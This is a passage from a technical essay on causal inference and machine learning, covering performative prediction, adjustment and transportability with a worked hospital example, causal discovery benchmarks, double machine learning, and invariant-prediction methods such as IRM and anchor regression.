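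The Substack post discussed what the early version had missed. The transformer correctly predicted that interest rates near zero would stay there, but not when they would rise. It also confidently predicted extreme deflation just as the largest surge in inflation since the 1980s began.

These forecasts describe an economy under the policies that governments actually chose. They don't show what would have happened under a different rule, so even perfect accuracy wouldn't address Lucas's critique. The distinction also matters for tools already in use. In 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) released BISTRO, a general-purpose forecasting model that economists can use to make "conditional" forecasts, such as a forecast of inflation given a certain path for another variable. If the model learned from observational data, such a forecast estimates inflation when the variable is seen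 to follow that path, which may differ from what inflation would be if policymakers made the variable follow it.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

In Lucas's examples, people respond to a policy. They, or the institutions they deal with, can also respond to a prediction. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) called a prediction performative if using it changes the distribution of the data it is meant to predict. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies the case in which the prediction Ŷ affects the outcome Y but not the inputs X. Its simplest example is Y = g(X) + αŶ, plus noise.

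Suppose a borrower's finances alone imply a default risk of X percent, and each point of predicted risk raises the interest rate enough to add half a point:

Y = X + 0.5Ŷ

The bank's first model predicts Ŷ = X. A borrower with X = 10 gets a prediction of 10% and has a true risk of 15%. The bank retrains on its records, and the new model, 1.5X, fits them perfectly, including held-out cases. Once the bank uses it, the same borrower gets a prediction of 15%, pays a higher rate, and has a risk of 17.5%. With squared error, the extra error from switching models is α² times the average squared difference between their predictions, which is 0.25 × 25 = 6.25 for borrowers with X = 10.

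Further retraining would give predictions of 17.5%, then 18.75%, and so on towards 20%. At 20% the prediction is correct, so retraining no longer changes it, and researchers call the model performatively stable. The model is still bad for everyone, because the same borrower would have had a risk of only 10% if the bank had charged the rate for a safe customer. The bank can't detect this problem by checking the model's accuracy on current data, because the predictions match the risk at the rates it already charges.

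Unlike the Phillips curve, the equation for Y does not change here. The prediction was already one of its inputs, so a bank that knew the effect of that input, E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)], could evaluate a new model before using it. Recording past predictions is necessary for this but not sufficient. While the bank used Ŷ = X, the formulas X + 0.5Ŷ, 1.5X and 1.5Ŷ fitted the records equally well. For a borrower with X = 10 whom a new model rates at zero risk, they predict 10%, 15% and 0%. The hospital data had the same lack of overlap, because every dose equalled the patient's severity.

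Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that when predictions are a fixed function of the inputs, the effect is not identifiable without further assumptions. They then give three situations in which it is:

- **Random variation in the predictions.** If the bank adds noise to its predictions, borrowers with the same finances get different rates, and the difference in their defaults shows the effect. This works for a new model whose predictions lie within the range that the noise covered. Lending rules may forbid it, but some systems already add noise to protect privacy.
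- **A prediction function more complex than the direct effect.** Suppose the old model was Ŷ = X + 0.01X², and the bank knows that finances affect default in a straight line. The records then show Y = 1.5X + 0.005X². The curved part can only have come through the prediction, whose effect must be 0.005/0.01 = 0.5.
- **Predictions that fall into categories.** If the bank labels everyone above a cutoff as high-risk, borrowers just above and just below it are nearly alike except for the label. A jump in defaults at the cutoff is the label's effect. Applying it to borrowers far from the cutoff requires the assumption that the label adds the same amount at every level of risk.

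They tested these conditions on US census data with simulated effects of predictions. When none of the conditions held, a model that took past predictions as an input did worse than one that left them out, because it attributed the outcome entirely to the prediction. Under each of the three conditions, the model that used past predictions did about as well on data from a new predictor as a model trained on that data. With 200,000 records, even a small amount of noise was enough.

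The results assume that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else's outcome, and that people don't alter their inputs to get a more favorable prediction. A borrower who moves money between accounts before applying for a loan would violate the second assumption. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend changing a deployed model in small steps, because the further its predictions move from past ones, the more any estimate of their effects depends on such assumptions.

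## Using a causal model to predict the effect of an intervention

Many decisions, like the bank's choice of a new model, depend on the effect of an action that nobody has taken yet. An analyst who knows which variables directly affect which others can often calculate that effect from ordinary records, even without knowing the exact equations.

### Adjusting for severity

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a severe form of a disease and half have a mild form. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. For every 1,000 patients, the records show:

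| Patients | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

Treated patients recover less often overall, even though they recover more often among both the severe and the mild cases. This happens because 80% of treated patients are severe cases, compared with 20% of untreated ones. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. A predictor trained only on treatment and recovery would give a recovery probability of 0.58 for treated patients and 0.70 for untreated ones. These predictions would be right for new patients as long as the doctors kept choosing whom to treat in the same way.

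Let S be severity, X treatment and Y recovery. Suppose that severity affects both treatment and recovery, that treatment affects recovery, and that no two of them have any other common cause. These assumptions form a causal graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The probability of any combination of values is then a product with one factor for each mechanism:

P(s, x, y) = P(s) P(x | s) P(y | s, x)

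If the doctors treat everyone, they replace the mechanism for X and leave the other two alone. The factor for X therefore drops out:

P(s, y | do(X = x)) = P(s) P(y | s, x)

Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, calls this the truncated factorisation. It holds for any graph without loops whose noise terms are independent. Summing over severity gives the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(X = x)) = Σₛ P(y | s, x) P(s)

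- Treating everyone: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70
- Treating no one: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

So the treatment raises recovery by 15 percentage points, even though treated patients recover 12 points less often than untreated patients. Both calculations use the same four recovery rates. The predictor weights them by how common severe cases are among treated or untreated patients, while the adjustment formula weights them by how common severe cases are among all patients.

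The same table can also support the opposite conclusion. Suppose the doctors had assigned treatment by coin flip, and S was a complication, recorded a week later, that the drug makes more common. The overall rates of 58% and 70% would then correctly predict the results of treating everyone and no one. Adjusting for S would hide the harm that the drug does by causing the complication. Because the numbers are identical in both cases, an analyst needs to know whether S came before or after treatment.

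Pearl's back-door criterion is a general rule for choosing which variables to adjust for. A back-door path is a chain of links from the treatment to the outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment. A set of variables is sufficient if none of them is an effect of the treatment and together they block every back-door path. Adjusting for a variable on a path blocks the path, unless two arrows on the path point into that variable. In that case the path is already blocked, and adjusting for the variable opens it.

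Suppose wealthy patients have more check-ups and, through better insurance, are more likely to get the treatment. Patients with an inherited risk also have more check-ups, and are less likely to recover. Check-ups affect both treatment and recovery, so the analyst has to adjust for them. But among patients with many check-ups, those who aren't wealthy are more likely to have the inherited risk. Adjusting for check-ups alone therefore creates a new association between treatment and recovery, so the analyst must also adjust for wealth, insurance or the inherited risk.

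In a graph with no hidden common causes, the direct causes of the treatment are always a sufficient set to adjust for. An analyst who knows everything the doctors consider when they choose a treatment can ignore the other causes of recovery.

### Carrying the result to another hospital

Suppose that 90% of the patients at a second hospital are severe cases, and that the treatment works there as it does at the first hospital for patients of the same severity. Only the weights change:

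- Treating everyone: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54
- Treating no one: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35

The effect is now 19 points instead of 15, because severe cases benefit more from treatment. The association in the records changes even more. If the second hospital's doctors also treat 80% of severe and 20% of mild cases, their treated patients recover more often than the untreated ones, 51% against 45%. At the first hospital, treated patients recover less often than untreated ones, although the two hospitals differ only in how many severe cases they have.

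Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask when such a calculation is justified. They call an effect transportable if experiments in one population, observations in another and stated assumptions about how the two differ are together enough to determine it. In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older. If z is age and an asterisk marks New York, the formula is

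P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

To check whether the formula applies, an analyst draws a selection diagram, which is a causal graph with a marker pointing to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. The formula is valid if the treatment doesn't affect z and if, once treatment is set and z is known, the markers give no further information about the outcome. A marker on age is harmless because the formula already accounts for age, and so is a marker on the treatment, because randomisation removes the effect of people's own choices, but a marker on the outcome itself makes the formula invalid.

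Reweighting can also be a mistake. Suppose the Los Angeles researchers recorded language skills instead of age, and that skills are related to the effect only because they depend on age. The Los Angeles effect then applies unchanged to New Yorkers who have different skills but the same ages, though not if their skills differ because they are older. The same problem would arise if the second hospital recorded 90% of its patients as severe because its staff use that label more often. If 50% were truly severe, treating everyone would give a recovery rate of 70%, not the 54% calculated by reweighting.

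When the treatment affects z, each value of z should be weighted by its share among people who take the treatment, not among everyone. Suppose a drug prevents heart attacks partly by lowering cholesterol. In a trial, 70% of treated patients reach low cholesterol. Heart attacks occur in 5% of these patients and 10% of the other treated patients, so the overall rate among treated patients is 6.5%. If only 40% of treated patients reach low cholesterol in a new population, the predicted rate rises to 8%. This calculation works if the populations differ only in how cholesterol responds to the drug and if no hidden cause affects cholesterol along with either drug use or heart attacks.

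Pearl and Bareinboim's simple tests can miss some transportable effects. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) presents a procedure that applies to any selection diagram. But the analyst still has to know which mechanisms the two populations share, which Pearl and Bareinboim admit takes more knowledge than drawing one causal graph. If every variable has a marker, nothing learned in the first population carries over.

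### What would have happened to one patient

The earlier calculation for one patient's dose used three steps, which Pearl, in *The Mathematics of Causal Inference*, sets out for strict counterfactuals in general. Suppose Y = 2X + U, and that someone observed X = 1 and Y = 3:

1. Infer the noise (abduction): U = 3 − 2 × 1 = 1.
2. Change the variable (action): replace the mechanism for X with X = 0, and keep U = 1.
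3. Recompute the outcome (prediction): Y = 2 × 0 + 1 = 1.

If X had been 0, Y would have been 1. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that leaving the abduction step out of a counterfactual calculation gives the ordinary effect of an intervention, and leaving out the action step gives an ordinary prediction.

The answer is exact because the noise is added, so the noise can be calculated from one observation. In the hospital example, we observe only whether a patient recovers, which gives much less information. We might ask whether a severe patient who went untreated and did not recover would have recovered with treatment. Of 100 severe patients, 30 recover without treatment and 50 with it. If treatment never prevents a recovery, 20 of the 70 who don't recover without it would have recovered with it, or 29%. If treatment prevents all 30 recoveries that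 would have happened without it, the figure is 50 of 70, or 71%. The graph and the recovery rates are compatible with both figures.

Even a model with the correct equations may predict the effect of an intervention badly. Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2026), in *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning*, simulated chaotic systems, in which small differences grow exponentially. If an error of 0.001 doubles every hour, for example, it exceeds 1 after ten hours. They gave their method the correct equations but added noise to the observations and slight errors to the parameters. The method could still track what the system actually did, because new observations kept correcting it. Its counterfactual predictions often went badly wrong, because there are no observations of events that didn't happen to correct them.

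### Where the graph comes from

Much of a causal graph usually comes from knowledge of the subject. Pearl notes that the missing arrows are the strong assumptions. Omitting an arrow rules out a direct effect, while drawing one allows for an effect that may be zero. Some combinations of missing arrows have consequences that an analyst can check. For example, if Z affects X, X affects Y, and there are no other links, then Z and Y must be independent among cases with the same X.

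Experiments can add arrows directly. If researchers set X at random and Y changes, then X affects Y, perhaps through other variables.

Discovery algorithms try to find the causal graph from data, many of them by testing which variables are independent and under what conditions. If X and Y both affect Z and nothing else connects them, they are independent overall but dependent among cases with the same Z. In a chain from X through Z to Y, X and Y are dependent overall but independent among cases with the same Z. A chain from Y through Z to X gives the same pattern, as does a graph in which Z affects both X and Y, so the algorithm can only return all three graphs. Severity, treatment and recovery each depend on the other two, so six graphs fit the data and no arrow has a definite direction, as one would expect from the causal hierarchy theorem.

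These algorithms also rely on faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only when the graph makes them so, and never because two effects happen to cancel. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, give an example in which they do cancel:

- X₁ = N₁
- X₂ = X₁ + N₂
- X₃ = 2X₁ − X₂ + N₃

X₁ raises both X₂ and X₃, but X₂ lowers X₃ by just enough that the correlation between X₂ and X₃ is exactly zero. An algorithm that relies on correlations, and takes zero correlation to mean no direct causal link, would conclude that X₂ and X₃ are both causes of X₁, which reverses two arrows and drops the third. Kugler and colleagues argue that researchers choose among such untestable assumptions mostly by convention. They also show that the choice of test can decide which algorithm looks best. On random graphs with 50 variables, the FLOP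 algorithm beat DirectLiNGAM, even though the data met all of DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. On simple chains, FLOP did worse because it found the links but guessed their directions.

Newer algorithms are neural networks that learn from many simulated datasets with known graphs. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 old and new methods using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect graph and 0 if no arrow is right. A pretrained network called FoundCause did best on data from simulated systems, with scores from 0.52 to 0.63. On 13 real datasets, its score fell to 0.21, while the best method scored 0.39. A method that also had interventional data scored 0.46 on seven of them. Experts drew many of the "true" graphs for the real datasets, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in those graphs.

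*Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) tested causal discovery methods on 2,901 US firms over 31 quarters. The task was to identify which of 71 corporate actions directly affect which of 11 items in a firm's accounts. Each method's score was how often it ranked an action-item pair that experts considered direct above one that they didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. In comparisons between items for the same action, the discovery methods scored between 0.53 and 0.70, while a simple lagged correlation scored 0.82. Part of that 0.82 came from some items being easy to affect in general. In comparisons between actions for the same item, the correlation scored 0.64 and the best discovery method 0.58.

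Many actions were too rare for any method to detect small effects, and the typical action shared its quarter with another action 89% of the time. The labels were also uncertain, since all three annotators agreed on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs. Still, an analyst with data like these would do better to use a discovery algorithm for suggestions than to accept its graph. Other methods look for relations that stay the same across several environments, without trying to recover the whole graph.

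### When a common cause is missing

If the first hospital hadn't recorded severity, nobody could adjust for it. Of its 1,000 patients, 500 received treatment, and 290 of those recovered. The 500 untreated patients might all have recovered with treatment, or none of them might have, so the recovery rate if everyone were treated could be anywhere from 29% to 79%. By the same reasoning, the rate if everyone went untreated could be anywhere from 35% to 85%. The effect of treatment could therefore be anywhere from −56 to +44 percentage points, and more records of the same kind would not narrow this range.

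A hidden common cause creates different problems for the other calculations. A discovery algorithm may mistake it for an arrow between its two effects. *FoundCause* (2026) tries to prevent this by training the network on simulated data in which hidden common causes are labelled. Without severity records, a trial at the first hospital would still find the 15-point effect there, but nobody could reweight the result for the second hospital. In the counterfactual example, the equation Y = 2X + U stays correct even if X and U share a cause. But an analyst who estimates the slope from such data might get 2.5 instead of 2, infer that U is 0.5, and conclude that Y would have been 0.5 instead of 1.

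Sometimes the hospital can find the effect another way, by sending a letter recommending the treatment to randomly chosen patients. If the letter raises the share who take the treatment by 20 percentage points and the recovery rate by 3 percentage points, the effect of the treatment is 3/20, or 15 percentage points. Economists call the letter an instrument, and the tax in the market for a taxed good was one too. This method requires that the letter affect recovery only through the treatment. The estimate also applies only to the patients whom the letter persuades, so if they were all severe cases, it would be 20 percentage points.

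Knowing part of the mechanism can also make up for the missing records. Suppose the treatment works only by clearing an infection, and severity doesn't affect whether the infection clears. If treatment raises the chance of clearing the infection by 50 percentage points, and clearing it raises the chance of recovery by 30 percentage points among patients with the same treatment, then treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, again 15 percentage points.

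Pearl's do-calculus shows whether a graph alone is enough to determine an effect from records. It has three rules for replacing expressions that contain do(x) with ones that analysts can estimate. If the rules can't remove every do(x), no other method can find the effect without further assumptions, such as linearity. The rules are enough for the infection example but not for the letter example, where the calculation also assumes that the letter puts nobody off the treatment.

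### Estimating the pieces with flexible learners

The adjustment formula needs only a small table when there is one two-valued confounder. When there are hundreds of confounders, hardly any two patients match on all of them, so analysts have to estimate recovery rates from patients who are merely similar, which is a prediction problem. In the 2020 blog post *Causally Colored Reflections*, Pearl argues that once a causal model has determined what to estimate, analysts can safely leave the prediction to algorithms that nobody can interpret.

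The simplest approach is to train a model m(x, s) of recovery, average its predictions over all patients with x set to 1 and again with x set to 0, and take the difference. Any error in the model carries over to the estimated effect. For example, if m predicts a recovery rate of 0.6 for severe treated patients when the true rate is 0.5, the estimated recovery rate from treating everyone is 0.75 instead of 0.70.

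Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2017), in *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects*, reduce this problem by training a second model, e(s), of the chance that a patient gets the treatment. For treating everyone, they average

m(1, S) + X (Y − m(1, S)) / e(S)

The added term corrects the estimate using m's errors on treated patients. In the example, severe treated patients make up 40% of all patients, and m is 0.1 too high for them. If e is correctly 0.8, the correction is −0.4 × 0.1/0.8 = −0.05, which brings the estimate to exactly 0.70. If e is also wrong, at 0.7, the estimate is about 0.693. The error is then about 0.007, compared with 0.05 without the correction, because it depends on the product of the two models' errors.

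Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) explains why it matters for flexible learners, many of which have only rough guarantees of how fast their errors shrink. The method also uses cross-fitting: analysts train the models on one part of the data, apply them to another and then swap the parts, so that no model makes predictions for records it may have memorised. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (2025) notes that, with both techniques, models whose errors shrink slowly can still yield valid confidence intervals for the effect.

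These methods can't correct for a missing confounder. Pearl points out that propensity scores, as statisticians call e(s), only help estimate the adjustment formula and can't make an insufficient set of variables sufficient. The methods also need overlap. If doctors treated only 1% of mild cases, each treated mild patient would count as 100 patients, and a few unusual recoveries could change the estimate.

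### Does an effect need a mechanism?

A randomised trial would have shown the 15-point effect without a causal graph. If a coin flip decided who got the treatment, on average 70% of treated and 55% of untreated patients would recover. Researchers would not need to record severity or know how the drug works. Lemon juice, likewise, prevented scurvy on British ships more than a century before chemists isolated vitamin C.

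The statistician Andrew Gelman accepts that a trial can measure an effect this way, but thinks the result is rarely useful without a model of the process behind it. Most effects are small and vary between people, and the purpose of a trial is usually to learn about people who weren't in it. In the hospital example, a trial with 400 patients would measure the average effect of 15 points with a standard error of about 5. The effect is 10 points larger for severe cases than for mild ones, but the standard error of that difference would be about 8 points, so the trial could easily miss it. The calculation for the second hospital depends on this difference, and knowing how the drug works could help to establish it.

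Heckman and Pinto similarly argue that, in economics, studies of treatment effects can show whether an existing programme worked, but not why it worked or whether another would be better. Such studies can also be misleading when one person's treatment affects other people's outcomes. A training scheme may raise the wages of a few hundred workers, but if a government trained everyone, the skill would no longer be scarce and the gain might disappear.

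A known mechanism doesn't establish an intervention's overall effect. Hospitals expose patients to germs, which can make them sicker, but it doesn't follow that going to hospital is bad for sick people. Each step in a proposed mechanism is also a causal claim that needs its own evidence, and the explanation has to stop at some level.

Part of the dispute is about words. In a 2022 reply to Gelman, Pearl objected to the claim that people speak of "causal" effects when they aren't modelling the process, because he considers a structural model to be a model of the process. The hospital graph includes a mechanism for recovery but reduces the biology to four recovery rates. That was enough to predict the effect at the second hospital, because the analyst only had to know that the mechanism was the same there, not how it worked.

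The four rates contain no information about a double dose, so they would not be enough to predict its effect. A model of how the body absorbs and clears the drug could at least predict its concentration in the blood. Doctors already use this kind of knowledge when they prescribe drugs to lower cholesterol. They raise the dose or add a second drug until cholesterol falls far enough. Trials that counted only deaths and heart attacks would have shown that the drugs work on average, but would not have given doctors a cholesterol target.

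## Training predictors to rely on relations that stay the same

An analyst without a causal graph may still have records from several hospitals, countries or years. A relation between the inputs and the outcome that is the same in all of them is more likely to hold in the next one than a relation that keeps changing. Some training methods are designed to find these stable relations.

These methods assume that changing one causal mechanism leaves the others as they are, and that knowing one gives no information about the others. Schölkopf and colleagues call this the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Their sparse mechanism shift hypothesis adds that a small change in a distribution usually comes from a change in only a few mechanisms.

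The two hospitals with different shares of severe cases fit this pattern, because only the first factor of P(s) P(x | s) P(y | s, x) differed between them. If the same distribution is factored in the reverse order, as P(y) P(x | y) P(s | x, y), all three factors differ. Recovery falls from 64% at the first hospital to 50% at the second. The share of recovered patients who had the treatment rises from 45% to 76%, and the share of severe cases among those treated and recovered patients rises from 69% to 95%. Stable factors are therefore much easier to find when the distribution is factored in causal order.

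The hypothesis describes only what "usually" happens, and what counts as one mechanism depends on the model. In Lucas's economy, the stable part of the output equation appeared only in a model that included people's expectations.

### Why direct causes give the smallest worst-case error

Suppose Y = f(C) + N, where C contains all the direct causes of Y and N is noise with mean 0 and variance σ². The inputs X include C and perhaps other variables, such as effects of Y. A predictor that outputs f(C) is wrong by N, so its expected squared error is σ² however anyone sets or shifts the inputs.

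Any other predictor g(X) must differ from f(C) for some combination of input values x, with causes c. If someone sets the inputs to x, Y is still f(c) + N, so the expected squared error of g is

σ² + (f(c) − g(x))²

This is more than σ², so g has a larger worst-case error than f. If f and g are linear, the difference can grow without limit, as it did for the formula 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂ when someone set X₂ to larger and larger values.

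The argument needs three assumptions:

- Nobody changes the mechanism for Y. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, let the noise variance change within a finite range, which affects the size of the worst-case error but not which predictor is best.
- The inputs include every direct cause that might shift. A missing cause is part of the noise, so the noise changes if that cause does.
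- Any combination of input values might occur.

Learning f by regression also requires the conditions described earlier: no hidden confounder, and data near the values of interest.

The third assumption is often too pessimistic. For example, if X₂ gets only moderately noisier, the formula that uses it is still more accurate than one that uses X₁ alone. The methods below differ largely in which shifts they guard against.

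### Testing every set of inputs

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from records of an outcome and a list of possible causes in at least two environments. The analyst doesn't need to know what differs between the environments, provided that nothing intervened on the outcome itself. The method, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

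1. For every subset of the inputs, test whether the best regression formula and the size of its errors are the same in all environments.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Return the inputs that all the remaining subsets have in common.

Take the system in which X₁ causes Y and X₂ is an effect of Y, and suppose that the variance of X₁ is 1 in one environment and 4 in another. With unlimited data, the tests give:

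| Inputs | Best formula in each environment | Error in each environment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 2 and 5 | Discard |
| X₁ | X₁ and X₁ | 1 and 1 | Keep |
| X₂ | 0.89X₂ and 0.95X₂ | 0.22 and 0.24 | Discard |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂ in both | 0.2 and 0.2 | Keep |

The two remaining subsets have only X₁ in common, so the method returns X₁. Choosing the more accurate of the two would have kept X₂ as well.

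If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5% of the time, the tests accept the true set of direct causes at least 95% of the time. When they do, any input common to all accepted subsets must be a direct cause. The method returns only these common inputs, so with probability at least 95%, everything it returns is a direct cause. Unlike many discovery algorithms, it doesn't assume faithfulness.

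To keep this guarantee, the method often returns few inputs. If the two environments had differed only in how noisy X₂ was, the empty set would also have passed, so the method would have returned nothing. For linear Gaussian systems, Peters and colleagues prove that a separate intervention on each input is enough to find all the direct causes. A second environment alone can also be enough if the noise in every input changes at once.

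The number of subsets doubles with each added input, so 20 inputs give more than a million. Analysts can first use another method to narrow down the inputs, but they then rely on that method to keep every true cause.

Peters and colleagues applied the idea to gene-knockout experiments. One gene's activity varied significantly more when researchers had knocked out other genes than in ordinary observations. The difference was no longer significant once they accounted for a second gene's activity, which makes the second gene a plausible cause of the first gene's activity.

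### One final layer for every environment

Testing subsets is no use for photographs, where the individual pixels aren't the causes of interest. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for such data. It starts from training examples labelled by environment. The model has two parts, a representation Φ that turns the input into features and a final layer w that predicts from them. Training solves

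minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where w must be the best final layer for Φ in every environment

Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. Suppose 80% of cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. The best final layer would give grass a different weight in each country, so the constraint rules out features that rely on grass. The output is a single predictor for all environments.

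Each constraint is a training problem of its own, so the authors use an approximation called IRMv1:

minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²]

In this version, Φ makes the whole prediction, and w is a single number that multiplies it. The slope is zero if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

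The best-known test, by Arjovsky and colleagues, uses images of handwritten digits. They labelled 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. They coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. Colour is an effect of the label here, and in training it predicts the label better than shape does, which is correct 75% of the time.

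| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM lowered training accuracy by 17 points and raised test accuracy by 50, without any information identifying colour as the problem. However, the task favoured IRM because the only unreliable feature changed between the two training environments.

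### Guarding against larger shifts of the same kind

Krueger and colleagues (2020) start from the same kind of data but compare how large the errors are in each environment. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe the proposal as penalising the variance of the risks. Up to a change of scale in λ, the objective is

average of Rᵉ + λ × variance of Rᵉ across environments

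The method is called risk extrapolation. If the noise in X₂ has variance 0.25 in one environment and 1 in another, the formula 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂ has errors of 0.2 and 0.68. Another increase of the same size in the variance would raise the error to 1.16. X₁ alone has an error of 1 in both environments, and the increase would not change it. The best formula gives X₂ a weight of 0.62 with λ = 0, 0.27 with λ = 100, and 0.07 with λ = 10,000.

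The penalty works against the causal formula if the outcome is noisier in one environment than in another. IRM can handle this, because extra noise in the outcome doesn't change the best formula for predicting the outcome from its causes.

*Anchor Regression*, by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, lets the analyst choose how large a shift to guard against. It needs a recorded "anchor" that disturbs the system from outside, such as the tax in the market for a taxed good. It divides each prediction error into a part that a linear regression on the anchor can predict and a remainder, and minimises

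average squared remainder + γ × average squared predictable part

With γ = 1, this is ordinary regression. As γ grows, the errors have to become unrelated to the anchor.

Suppose that the tax has varied independently of u and v, and that all three have variance 1. Buyers and sellers behave as before, so the true demand slope is −2. The anchor regression of quantity on price then has the slope

−(1 + 2γ) / (2 + γ)

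This is exactly the slope that ordinary regression would find if the variance of the tax were γ times as large. The squared errors for different future variances of the tax are:

| γ | Slope | Tax variance 0 | Tax variance 1 | Tax variance 4 | Tax variance 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 6.75 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 3.33 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.42 |
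| No limit | −2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The causal slope is best only when shifts are very large. More generally, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for linear systems, anchor regression minimises the worst-case error over shifts up to a size set by γ, in the directions in which the anchor has already moved the system.

The method works even when a hidden confounder, such as how keen buyers are, raises both price and quantity. But it does not protect against buyers becoming less sensitive to price, because the tax never caused such a change. The slope approaches −2 only because the tax affects buyers through the price alone.

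### Too few environments, or the wrong ones

In the table of subsets, the formula 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂ was the same in both environments, with an error of 0.2 in each. IRM and risk extrapolation would therefore both select it over X₁ alone, and nothing in those data shows that X₂ could become unreliable.

Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that if the observed inputs are a linear mixture of reliable and unreliable features, and the environments differ enough, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more environments than unreliable features. With fewer environments, its best solution relies on unreliable features.

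Suppose a model has to tell cows from camels in photographs whose backgrounds are scored for greenness and dampness. Each score has variance 1 for either animal. In one country, greenness averages 2 for cows and −2 for camels, while dampness averages 1 and −1. In another country, these averages are swapped between the two scores. The sum of the scores averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both countries, with the same spread, so a classifier based on the sum satisfies IRM's constraint and is about 98% accurate in both. In a third country, where both scores average −1 for cows and 1 for camels, its accuracy is about 8%. If the third country had been in the training data, no combination of the two scores would have satisfied the constraint.

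IRM may have done well on the coloured digits because they had one unreliable feature and two environments. Ordinary photographs could have hundreds of unreliable features.

IRM can also fail when the model is nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that ignores the unreliable features for inputs close to those in the training environments and uses them, as ERM would, everywhere else. IRM's penalty on this predictor is exponentially small in the number of unreliable features. If the relation between those features and the label reverses in a new environment, the predictor can be wrong almost every time. Risk extrapolation and similar methods can fail in the same way. Training environments that covered all the possibilities would prevent this, but ERM would then do about as well as these methods.

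The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Still, the penalty does almost nothing to prevent that.

IRMv1 can fail on simple problems too. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that it can miss the natural stable relation in problems much like the ones that motivated IRM, and then generalise worse than ERM, partly because it checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which the model is too simple. If Y = X² and environments differ in how widely X spreads around zero, the only linear rule that passes always predicts zero, even though X determines Y completely. Guo, Zhang and colleagues found in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM can also do much worse when the unreliable feature is strongly tied to the label.

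*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a different condition, that the model's average output for each label should be the same in every environment. On one version of the coloured digits, IRMv1 had a test loss of 0.69, the same as a model that always answers 50%. The new method's loss was 0.64, and an ideal model given the right features had a loss of 0.58. On another version, the new method's loss was 0.29, compared with 0.24 for the ideal model, 0.47 for the better of two ways of training IRMv1, and 0.73 for ERM.

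### Hidden confounding

When neither hospital recorded severity, the slope of recovery on dose was −0.97 in one and +0.5 in the other, so no single formula based on dose is best in both. IRM could only return a constant. Invariant causal prediction would reject every subset of inputs, including the empty one, which is at least a sign that an assumption has failed.

Peters and colleagues describe a version of their test that allows for a hidden confounder. Instead of running a regression, the analyst looks for a number b such that Y − bX has the same distribution in every environment. Its variance is

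- first hospital: (1 + b)² + 0.01(2 − b)² + 0.01
- second hospital: (1 + b)² + (2 − b)² + 0.01

These are equal only if b = 2, the drug's true effect. The hospital plays the same role here as the letter that recommended a treatment to random patients, so it must affect recovery only through the dose. Unlike the letter, it doesn't have to change the average dose, because a change in the dose's spread is enough. But when there are many inputs, searching for the right coefficients is much harder than running a regression for each subset.

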